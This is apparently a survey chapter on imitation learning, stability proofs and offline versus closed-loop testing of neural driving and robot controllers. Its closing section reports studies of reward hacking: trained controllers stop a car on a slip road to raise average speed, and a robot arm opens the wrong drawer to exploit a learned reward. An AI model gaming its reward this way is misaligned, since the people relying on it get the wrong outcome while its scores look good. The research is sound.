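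1. Record the teacher's drives and train a network on them.
2. Let the network drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher for the right command in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new network on all of it, and return to step 2.

For cruise control, the teacher could be the MPC controller, which would need only computing time to label states. Getting a human driver to label thousands of states is harder.

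Now let $\varepsilon$ be the network's error rate on the states it reaches when it drives. Ross and colleagues compare a series of drives in which the network drives for the first $t$ steps and the teacher drives the rest. Raising $t$ by one changes who chooses a single action. The network's action differs from the teacher's with probability $\varepsilon$, and a different action adds at most $u$ to the total cost, because the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the $T$ changes gives an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$.

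With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $T = 100$ and $u = 2$, the bound is 0.2 instead of 10. Using the same $\varepsilon$ for both methods overstates DAgger's advantage a little, since a network may well make more mistakes on its own states than on the teacher's. The advantage also depends on $u$, which is small if the teacher can recover from any single mistake within a few steps. If one bad command can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ can be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again.

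The full guarantee for DAgger also includes a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. It applies to the best network found during those rounds, and its $\varepsilon$ is the lowest error that any single network of the chosen type could achieve on all the states collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights.

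Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain imitation can do better than the quadratic bound. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that one drive in ten contains a single mistake, or that one drive in a thousand is wrong throughout. In the worst case, the average loss per drive is 10 for the first pattern and only 0.1 for the second. Foster and colleagues show that enough recorded drives limit the share of drives with any mistake, however long the drives are. A drive without mistakes is identical to the teacher's, so the loss grows in proportion to $T$ and not $T^2$.

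The result requires that the teacher always takes the same action in the same state and that one of the candidate networks matches the teacher exactly. The network must also use the same weights at every step and be trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes giving the teacher's action a low probability.

### Commands that vary continuously

Foster and colleagues' bound, like the quadratic one, counts an action as either right or wrong. That suits a network that chooses between "left" and "right", but a cruise controller outputs a real number. If the teacher commands −1 m/s² and the network commands −1.001 m/s², that counts as a mistake. The network's error rate is then close to 1 however well it has learned, so neither bound is useful.

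Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the error instead and found that the cost can grow exponentially. A simplified version of their example has one state variable:

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.1\,x_t + u_t.$$

The teacher has access to the sign, which the network lacks. Because the teacher keeps $x$ at 0, its recordings contain only zeros and don't reveal the sign. Suppose a small error by the network pushes $x$ to 0.001, and the network's command near zero is $k x$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $1.1 + k$ if the sign is plus, or by $-1.1 + k$ if it is minus. A slope of $k = -1.1$ removes the error in one step if the sign is plus, but multiplies it by −2.2 at each step if the sign is minus. For any $k$, at least one of the two factors has a magnitude of 1.1 or more.

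This is the wrong-sign cruise controller again: a teacher that never lets a shortfall develop never shows how to correct one.

The plant in this example is unstable by itself, but the main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues uses plants in which errors fade both without control and under the teacher's control. Commanding zero would be safe for these plants but would not match the teacher's recorded commands, and any smooth network that matches them makes one of two possible plants unstable. The cost is then at least a constant times $1.05^T\varepsilon$ until it reaches a cap, where $\varepsilon$ is now the size of the error on the teacher's drives. For plants that may be unstable by themselves, the factor is $2^T$, and no method that learns only from the teacher's recordings avoids it in every case. An error grows a thousandfold in 142 steps at the lower rate and in 10 steps at the higher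 one.

When a network was trained on a simulated version of the stable plant, its error on held-out recordings fell throughout training while the plant's deviation grew. Random commands did better than any of the trained networks because the plant settled by itself.

These theorems show that bad cases exist, and the growth rates are for plants that Simchowitz and colleagues designed to be hard. The main theorem also assumes a smooth network, so strictly it doesn't cover a ReLU network, whose output has corners. Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate the controller of a simulated walking robot, which also takes continuous commands, and found that the networks' performance relative to that controller did not get worse as the task got longer.

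### When imitation avoids exponential growth

Simchowitz and colleagues' argument fails if the learner knows the plant, because the learner can then reject any network that makes the loop unstable. It also fails if the teacher's drives vary enough to reveal its slope in every direction. Zhang and colleagues propose two ways to avoid the problem without knowing the plant.

One is action chunking, in which the network outputs several commands at a time and the plant carries them out before the network receives new readings. If errors in the plant fade on their own, a long enough chunk lets them fade before the network can amplify them. A car that takes acceleration commands doesn't meet this condition, because an unwanted 1 m/s of speed stays until something removes it.

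For plants like that, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the teacher's commands on some drives. The plant carries out the noisy commands, but the recordings keep the commands the teacher intended. The recordings then contain small deviations and the teacher's corrections. Their proof assumes that the plant and the teacher are smooth, and that errors fade when the teacher is in control. Unlike DAgger, the method needs only one round of recording.

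Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether errors fade by themselves in twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. Goyal changed one action by about a trained network's typical error, replayed the remaining actions, and fitted a growth rate to the resulting deviation over 24 steps. By the fitted rate, the deviation clearly shrank by at least half in no more than 5.5% of the states in any task, and clearly at least doubled in 3% to 31% of them. Most states fell in between. The rates varied widely within a single task, so the single number that the theorems assume for the whole plant describes these tasks poorly. Letting the network react to new readings rarely made a growing error shrink.

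Errors may grow in a controller that copies a teacher, even if the teacher makes every disturbance fade exponentially. In *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, Xia, Li and Mou (2026) studied a one-dimensional model of the hot, electrically charged gas in a fusion reactor. They constructed a controller that copies the teacher with an arbitrarily small error on the teacher's runs. This error sets off a wave that never appears in those runs and grows by about 29% per unit of time.

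If the controller instead has a small error on the states it reaches itself, which is the goal of DAgger, Xia and colleagues prove that the disturbance grows at most polynomially. However, the bound contains the ninth power of time and holds only for a limited period. Doubling that period requires an error about 23 times smaller.

They also prove a more encouraging result for linear plants with linear controllers. The copied controller keeps the plant stable if the copying error is small, the teacher would make the plant stable, and the teacher's recordings vary in every direction of the state. For cruise control, which is nearly linear, this last condition would mean recording a variety of gaps and closing speeds.

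### Stability certificates

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if errors fade when this particular network controls the plant, the extra cost is at most $C(2+L)/(1-\rho)$ times the network's total error on the teacher's drive. Here $L$ is the network's steepest slope, and a deviation shrinks at least as fast as $C\rho^t$. The factor does not depend on the length of the drive. For $C = 1$, $L = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, it is 25.

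The usual way to prove that errors fade is to find a Lyapunov function. This is a function $V$ of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing while the system runs. The state then has to approach the target, like a ball rolling down into a bowl with friction. For the well-behaved cruise controller without its offset, and with $v = \dot{e}$, one such function is

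$$V = 0.08\,e^2 + 0.2\,e v + v^2, \qquad \dot{V} = -0.01\,e^2 - 0.4\,v^2.$$

$\dot{V}$ is negative everywhere except at the target, so every shortfall shrinks toward zero. If the network's response to the gap has the wrong sign, $V$ increases whenever the car is too close and the gap is steady, so the proof fails.

A network may have the right slope only in part of its range, say while the shortfall is under 10 m either way. The proof then covers only starting states with $V < 7$, because that is the largest such set that stays within the range. A car that is 5 m too close and closing at 2 m/s has $V = 8$, so the proof doesn't cover it, although its shortfall would peak at 7.9 m and then shrink. Such proofs usually cover only part of the region of attraction, which *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) defines as the set of starting states from which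 the system is sure to reach its target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that a network that uses a magnet to hold an iron ball in the air also works over a larger region than its proof guarantees.

A stable system can still be unsafe. The same car's shortfall grows by almost 3 m before it shrinks, which could easily violate a requirement on the gap.

For a neural controller, guessing $V$ by hand is rarely practical, so researchers often train a second network to serve as $V$. *Hyperlyve* (2026) points out that a trained $V$ may meet the conditions at every sampled state but fail between them, so it divides a ReLU network into the regions where the network is linear and checks each one. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that approximate methods often can't certify states close to the target,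 where $V$ barely changes. If a controller acts in steps, the system could also leave the certified region between two decisions, so *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) accounts for every state the system can reach in one step.

A certificate also holds only for the plant model used in the proof. In a benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), that model is a small neural network that imitates a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions. A successful proof shows that the controller stabilizes this network, but applying the result to the drone requires separately showing that the drone behaves the same way.

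### Rounding

Most of these proofs treat the network's output as an exact real number, but on-board computers round it. Rounding is usually harmless when the controller has the right slope. For example, a constant rounding error of 0.001 m/s² would leave the cruise controller above with a shortfall of 2 cm. Rounding matters more when a proof leaves no margin for error.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot that rolls towards a wall and can't reverse. In each control cycle it may choose any speed that won't take it past the wall before the next cycle. This rule is provably safe with exact arithmetic. But if a cycle lasts one second and the robot is 10 cm from the wall, the rule allows 0.1 m/s, and if rounding turns this into 0.101 m/s, the robot hits the wall. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because rounding could also turn a speed of 0 into 0.001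 m/s, which covers the last 10 cm in 100 seconds. Repairing the proof requires changing the system, for example by letting the robot reverse.

They found a similar weakness in the ACC control envelope that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had proved safe. The envelope assumed that the car could brake at exactly its maximum. Under the stricter ACC requirement, if the ego car is travelling at 25 m/s behind a lead car at 20 m/s and has 10.7 cm more than the required distance, braking at 3 m/s² is just enough, but braking at 2.9 m/s² leaves it about 5 cm short.

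Teuber, Lohar and Beckert changed the envelope and proved that the network stays safe as long as the acceleration is within 1.0 of the network's exact output. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic. They then generated a version of the network for a small chip. This version uses 31 or 32 bits per number, and its rounding error provably stays within that limit. The limit covers errors in the brakes as well as in the arithmetic, so if rounding error alone reached it, the proof would not allow for any additional error from a weak brake.

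Rounding can have a larger effect on a network that chooses between a few fixed commands. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert also tested an ACC network that scores three commands (full braking, zero acceleration and full acceleration) and carries out the one with the highest score. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny rounding error can replace full braking with a different command. They proved that this network stays safe for errors of up to 0.01, so errors of that size can change the choice only where the other command is also safe.

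## Tests of the same network alone and in the loop

If small errors can grow in the loop, a network that does well on recordings may still drive badly. Researchers have measured how often this happens by testing the same networks in two ways. In an offline test, the network receives recorded inputs, and the tester compares its commands with reference commands. In an online test, the network drives a car, usually in a simulator, and the tester measures what the car does.

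### Three steering networks

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three public end-to-end networks that turn camera images into steering angles. The networks were entries in a competition held by the education company Udacity and had learned from a human driver's recorded steering. Both the offline and online tests used PreScan, a commercial simulator that models the physics of the car.

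Ul Haq and colleagues generated 90 scenarios, which between them cover every pair of values of 32 settings such as road type and weather. For the offline test, the simulator produced a series of images for each scenario, along with the steering angle $\theta_i$ that the road required at each image. The score is the mean absolute error of the network's angles $\hat\theta_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\theta_i - \hat\theta_i|.$$

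In the online test, the network steered the car through the same scenario, and the score was the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane. A drive failed online if that distance reached about 1 m, and failed offline if the mean error reached 2.5°. The two limits are roughly equivalent, because a car heading 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts 1 m in 2.7 seconds, which is a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time.

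| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Passed offline, failed online | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed offline, passed online | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

The tests disagreed in 46% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In 150 of these 152 disagreements, the network passed the offline test but failed the one in the loop. In the other two, the results were close to both limits, and the car would have drifted too far on a longer road. For each network, the rank correlation between the two scores was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both tests put the scenarios in the same order.

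Ul Haq and colleagues emphasise that large offline errors led to violations online, and 74 of the 76 tests that failed offline also failed online. But the networks failed 224 of all 270 online tests (83%), so about 63 of 76 tests picked at random would have failed too. Passing offline was a poor predictor of passing online, since 77% of the drives that passed offline failed online.

The high failure rate also limits how far these percentages apply elsewhere. The competition's test footage was all sunny, but the scenarios included snow and rain. The two tests might disagree less often for a network that rarely leaves its lane.

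The limits affect the percentages too. The 2.5° limit is based on treating a steering error as an error in the car's direction. If the angle is that of the front wheels, a steady error makes the car turn, and in a car with 2.7 m between its axles, about 0.6° is enough to move it 1 m in the same time. A stricter offline limit would have caught more of the unsafe drives, but Ul Haq and colleagues report that when they halved the limit, many disagreements remained and the offline test was still the more optimistic. The correlations don't depend on the limits.

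### Why small errors escape the offline score

In one scenario, the network's steering error was below 1° on every image, but when the network drove the car, the car went more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that add up over time.

If the front wheels of the same car point 1° too far left for 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h and the network does not correct this, the car ends up about 1.6 m too far left. If the 1° error instead switches sides every tenth of a second, the car ends up about 6 cm off. The mean absolute error is 1° in both cases because it ignores the direction of each error.

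*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared several offline scores of 45 steering networks with the share of trips that each network completed in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Among the half of the networks that did best offline, the mean squared steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 with driving success (ignoring the sign, since a lower error is better), and the mean absolute error had a correlation of 0.61. Adding up signed errors over successive images gave no improvement, although by the reasoning above it should have predicted driving better.

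Codevilla and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding views from two cameras that faced 30° to either side, which raised the correlation of the squared error from 0.39 to 0.77. These views resemble what a car's camera records after the car turns off course, so errors on them indicate whether the network would steer back. The accumulation of small errors is probably only part of the explanation, because a network that steers back can keep them from adding up.

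A brief, large error can also have little effect on the average. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar offline errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

### A replication with a model car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, argued that averaging over the whole drive had caused much of the disagreement. They also objected to the reference angles, which came from a car that stayed on course and so received different images from a car about to leave its lane. Using their own versions of Autumn and Chauffeur, they repeated the first version of the experiment, which Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) had published as *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*.

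The test vehicle was a Donkey Car, a radio-controlled model car with a camera, which drove on an 11 m track and in a simulated copy of it. For each network, each setting included 18 scenarios in which altered camera images (with added fog or blur, for example) made the car leave the track, and 18 scenarios from a normal lap.

On the simulated track, the average error over the whole drive missed 11 of the 18 failures for Autumn and 9 for Chauffeur. Stocco and colleagues then measured the error only in the three seconds before the car left the track, and took each reference angle from the most similar image in the training data. This score missed two failures for Autumn and none for Chauffeur. Across all 36 scenarios, it matched the online test result 94% of the time for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, it matched 83% of the time for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur.

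Most of the disagreements on the physical car were false alarms, in which the network steered differently from the human driver but stayed on the track. In one case, the network began a left turn a few frames earlier than the driver did.

Stocco and colleagues take these results as strong support for offline testing. The results show that large errors usually came just before a failure and that averaging had hidden many of them. But an engineer can compute this score only after running the online test to find out when the car leaves the track. The car may also already be off course during those three seconds, so smaller, earlier errors could have caused some of the large ones.

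### Faults and simulators

Comparing the two scores shows that they disagree, but not which fault caused a violation. If a car leaves its lane on a snowy bend, the cause could be a lack of snow in the training data or badly tuned weights, and either could produce the same pair of scores.

The online result also depends on the simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated drives with stretches of real footage that had similar steering, and compared the networks' offline errors on both. The errors differed by 2° on average for Chauffeur and by less than 0.7° for the other two networks. This comparison tests the simulator's images, but not whether the simulated car moves like a real one.

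For *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella trained three networks to steer a model car on a physical track and again on a simulated one. For each network, the range of steering angles did not differ significantly between the two settings, but the car's position on the track did. The physical car followed a less smooth path. Possible reasons include noisier images and the delay between a command and the car's mechanical response, which the simulator left out.

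The physical and simulated cars also failed at different rates. With noise, blur and similar changes to the images, the physical car left the track for good in 191 of 285 runs, compared with 152 of 285 for the simulated car. With small image changes designed to mislead the network, the simulated car failed more often, leaving the track at least briefly in 32 of 36 runs, compared with 22 of 36 for the physical car. So a simulator can both miss failures and produce ones that would not happen in reality. These were slow model cars on an empty track, and the size of the gap could be quite different for a full-sized car in traffic.

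### Current driving systems

Many newer end-to-end systems, called planners, output a path for the next few seconds instead of a single steering angle. Researchers usually call tests of planners open-loop (offline) or closed-loop (online). The traditional open-loop score is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, simulates the car following the planned path for four seconds and checks whether it collides, leaves the road or fails to make progress.

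*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for 83 planners. Of these, 46 were trained networks and the rest followed hand-written rules. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners scored on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA.

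| Comparison | Planners | Open-loop score | Correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 83 | Displacement error | Almost none |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 | Simulated path, one stage | 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 | Simulated path, two stages | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Displacement error | Not significant |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | NAVSIM, overall | 0.90 |
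| Wang and colleagues | 8 | NAVSIM, progress only | 0.83 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | NAVSIM, collisions only | 0.45 |

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for displacement error, but the scores they list give about −0.14. With seven planners, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The scores that predict driving well already contain part of the loop, because they simulate the car and judge what it does against requirements. The main thing a one-stage score leaves out is how the car's movement changes the planner's next input. Cao and colleagues' two-stage method adds an approximation of this:

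1. The planner plans a path from a recorded situation, and a simulated car follows it for four seconds.
2. The planner then plans again from several prepared starting points, up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver ended up.
3. The score from the first stage is multiplied by an average of the second-stage scores, in which the starting points nearest to the car's simulated position count most.

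This takes an average of 13 planner runs per scenario, while the full closed-loop simulation takes 80. The planners in the comparison received exact positions of the road and other vehicles, so the correlations don't cover errors in reading camera images.

Cao and colleagues also tested a camera-based network on artificial images. It scored 61.0 on images from the human driver's path and 44.2 on images from the prepared starting points. Its map of the surroundings was almost as accurate at the prepared starting points (36.9, compared with 37.6 on the human driver's path), so the drop came mainly from worse planning away from that path.

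The open-loop collision score may still predict collisions, despite its low correlation with the closed-loop score in Wang and colleagues' data. Bench2Drive, the closed-loop test, deducts points for driving too slowly, so a planner can avoid collisions and still score poorly. SafeDrive, for example, had the best collision score of the eight planners on NAVSIM but came fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution.

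The eight planners also differ in their sensors and training data, and one planner's closed-loop score can vary by about 5 points between runs. *iPad* (2025) reduces the differences between planners by comparing 20 versions of one planner, saved at different points in training. The open-loop progress score again correlated positively with closed-loop performance, but the collision-related scores correlated negatively. This may be because the recorded traffic in the open-loop test does not react to the car.

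Closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation. *WorkIng* (2026) compares two planners on simulated roadworks and finds that their overall scores differ by only 0.02, although one made more progress and the other committed fewer infractions. Replaying a recording could not reveal that trade-off, because it fixes the car's progress. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Bench2Drive's comfort limits come from expert driving sampled ten times a second, and earlier work had not checked whether these limits still measure comfort in a closed-loop test.

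### What offline tests can save

Offline tests are much faster than online tests. A single online test in Ul Haq and colleagues' experiment took up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer, and the whole project needed about 350 hours of simulation. An offline test only has to run the network on existing images, so it is a sensible way to reject networks with large errors before simulating a drive.

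Offline scores can also help to choose between versions of one design. Codevilla and colleagues varied one training or design choice at a time and checked whether the version with the best offline score also drove best. The version with the lowest mean squared error drove best in 6 of 12 comparisons. When the score was instead how often the error was large relative to the required steering angle, the best-scoring version drove best in 10 of 12. Wang and colleagues also cite a report from the self-driving company Waymo, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within one family of networks as the amount of training increased. The relationship did not carry over to other families.

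The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulator that reacts to the car. Engineers could save time if they knew in advance which scenarios need only the offline test. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for such scenarios with a program that learns rules from examples, running extra tests that brought their total to more than 700 scenarios. Their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree, for Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, was right only 71% of the time, give or take 10 percentage points. A rule for predicting disagreement was right 95% of the time for Autumn on curved roads.

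The rules also differed between networks, so an engineer would need new online tests to learn them for each one. Ul Haq and colleagues do expect offline testing to be enough for a network that only warns the driver, because its errors don't steer the car and so can't build up in the same way.

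## Training experiments that produce faulty controllers

Researchers often produce a fault in a controller on purpose to find out what causes it. They train two controllers that differ in one respect, such as the training recordings or the reward, and run both on the same task. Chance in training can also make two networks behave differently, so careful researchers repeat the training several times.

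Much of the recent work uses robot arms instead of cars. The controller is often a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. According to *FLARE* (2026), such a network typically learns by imitating people's successful demonstrations.

### States missing from the training data

Successful demonstrations rarely show how to correct a mistake. *FLARE* distinguishes an unfamiliar robot pose from unfamiliar surroundings. A robot that misses a cup but leaves it standing only has to try again from its new position, while a robot that knocks the cup over has to stand it back up first.

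Driving networks have the same problem. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examined SimLingo, a widely used camera-based network that learned from an expert's recorded drives. In closed-loop tests, SimLingo came much closer to colliding with other vehicles, measured in seconds to impact, than the expert had in the training data. This shows that the network reached unfamiliar states, but it doesn't show why, because poor driving from any cause would lead to near-collisions.

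A better test adds the missing states and keeps the amount of data the same. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) did this for a simulated robot that picks up trash. It further trained two copies of the same trained network, one on 9 to 10 hours of recoveries from states in which the network had failed, and the other on about as many hours of ordinary successes. The recoveries helped more, so the benefit did not come only from having more data.

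*CARE* (2026) tested corrective recordings on a physical two-armed robot, running 100 trials of each of four tasks. With the complete method, which includes other components besides the recordings, the average success rate of π0, a VLA model, rose from 30.8% to 50.0%.

Adding recovery demonstrations to the training data is a limited remedy. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), mixing in human demonstrations gave a recovery rate of 71.2%, while training the network on the same data to treat corrective motions separately gave 85.0%. Leaving the corrective part on all the time lowered the success rate in normal operation from 80% to 70%.

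Training a controller from a wider range of starting states doesn't always improve it. *Race to Recovery* (2026) trained controllers to regain control of a car. One that trained only on recovery succeeded from 94 test states. Two others trained from a wider range of starting states, without learning to race first, and neither recovered from more than 94. A controller that had first learned to race recovered from 109.

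A network can also recover from an error without having seen a recovery in training. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports that a simulated car left the road, steered back and continued along its route. The training drives had started at most 0.25 m and 3° off course, and contained no recovery demonstrations. One possible explanation is that the network learned the right slope of steering against deviation from these small deviations, and that the slope held for larger ones. The author did not count the recoveries and does not claim to know the mechanism.

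### Cues that merely accompany the right action

A network can also fail in familiar states if it has learned to react to the wrong thing, an error researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that learns from images including the dashboard may brake only when the light is on. Its commands match the recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking.

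The controller's previous command can mislead the network in the same way. Suppose a teacher brakes five separate times during a 50-second drive. The teacher switches between braking and not braking at only 10 of the 500 decisions, so a network that always repeats the previous choice matches the teacher 98% of the time. When the network drives, the previous choice is its own, so if it starts without braking, it will never brake.

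De Haan and colleagues tested this on several simulated tasks, including a one-legged hopping robot and the video game Pong. They trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations. One also received the previous action, while the other received random noise in its place or, in the games, the unaltered image. Both predicted the teacher's actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly. But the network that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it had the lower prediction error but played worse.

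In a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), one of two otherwise identical networks also received the car's recent path. The network with the path predicted held-out recordings of driving better, but scored 145 for distance driven, compared with 269 for the other network. It averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, although the counts varied widely. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the worse driving, because it would also have made the predictions on held-out recordings worse.

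De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter:

1. Split the observation into separate quantities and train one network that can work with any subset of them.
2. Run the network with different subsets and record the total reward each time.
3. Estimate from these rewards which quantities help, and keep only those.

For the hopping robot and a car that must climb out of a valley, this method identified the right inputs after tens of runs. It works less well when the quantities are mixed together, as they are in the pixels of an image. De Haan and colleagues had also planted the misleading cues themselves. Later methods need less experimentation. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the previous action, so its method can train a controller without running it. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded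 Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues remove misleading inputs by choosing the states from which the system starts. They tested this on two simple simulated systems.

Robot controllers still have this fault. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a physical robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull appeared with a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. The researchers used a method called Cupid to estimate which demonstrations were causing the failures. Rebalancing the data accordingly raised the success rate to 84%.

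Another method compared failed and successful runs and incorrectly identified the stacked book as the cause of failure, apparently because the book was present when the robot failed. An engineer who diagnoses causal confusion by comparing runs can therefore mistake a correlation for a cause, as the network did.

Large datasets don't necessarily prevent this. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes the problem to how researchers build them, by combining many smaller datasets that each vary little but differ a lot from one another. If one laboratory always films one task from one angle, for instance, the network can identify the task from the angle alone. One remedy is to record more varied data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) instead trains the network's internal predictions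 to depend more on how the task unfolds and less on how the scene looks. Changes of camera, lighting and background still lowered the network's success rate, but by less than for comparable models.

### Rewards that leave something out

In reinforcement learning, the reward has to cover everything that matters. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published reward functions to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the car that crashed the higher total. For example, if a car earns 1 point for each percent of the route and loses 20 for a crash, the car that crashes halfway scores 30 and the parked car scores 0.

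A larger penalty may still be too small. Knox and colleagues calculate the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where $G$ is the total reward. In the same example, a penalty of 150 makes the crash worth −100 and a success 100, so $p$ is 0.5. The reward therefore rates a car that crashes on half its trips as highly as one that stays parked. To accept only one crash in a thousand trips, the penalty would have to be almost 100,000. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would approve a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

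If the penalty for crashing is too large, a network that drives badly at first may learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained networks of different sizes on them, and scored the networks with the reward they had intended. For five of the nine flawed rewards, scores on the intended reward fell as the networks became more capable, and in four of these cases they fell suddenly.

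In one traffic task, networks were trained with a flawed reward for high average speed instead of the intended reward for short journeys. Small networks learned to merge the car from a slip road onto a highway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Stopping can raise the average speed. If merging slows 20 cars to 22 m/s, the average is 22 m/s. If one car stops and the other 19 continue at 25 m/s, the average is 23.75 m/s, but the stopped car never completes its journey. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this failure.

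Whether such behaviour is a fault depends on what the controller is required to do. In another of the five cases, the larger networks gave a simulated diabetic patient more insulin, which reduced the medical risk. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the goal they had chosen was to keep treatment costs low.

They also tried to detect bad networks automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

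#### Learned rewards

Robot researchers increasingly use a second network as the reward, which estimates from images of what the robot did whether it completed its instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested one such network, Robometer, on the task of opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. They started with a controller of about 250 million weights that had learned by imitation, then trained it further in simulation, using Robometer as the reward in some runs and the simulator's exact record of the drawer's position in others. They then tested the controllers on a physical arm.

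| Further training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other drawers reset | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Each row covers 120 trials. Robometer training made the arm succeed more often, but it also nearly tripled the share of trials in which the arm opened the wrong drawer. An engineer watching only the success rate would have missed this increase.

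Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that rewards a controller but penalizes it for departing too far from its original behaviour. The best controller under this scheme changes the probability of each possible run $\tau$ from $\pi_0(\tau)$ to

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. In the simulation, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61, and all runs together 0.32, because most runs achieved little. Both outcomes therefore became more common, even though successes scored slightly higher.

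This also gives engineers a test they can do before training. They can run the original controller, label the outcomes and compare the average reward for each type. In a cube-stacking task, they can compare wrong-cube outcomes with successes alone, because the wrong cube takes the place of the right one. The test was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and in seven they had made the prediction beforehand.

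For the last row of the table, Luo and colleagues put the other drawers back in their original positions after each simulated run, produced new images and used Robometer to score them. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing extra. This method requires a simulator that can move objects back, and they tried it on only two tasks.

Learned rewards can also fail completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot earned increasing predicted reward for assembling a nut but never completed the task. An inaccurate score can cause bad decisions after training too. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues had a VLA model propose several actions and a separate program choose the best one. When they introduced errors into that program, giving it more actions to choose from could make the choice worse.

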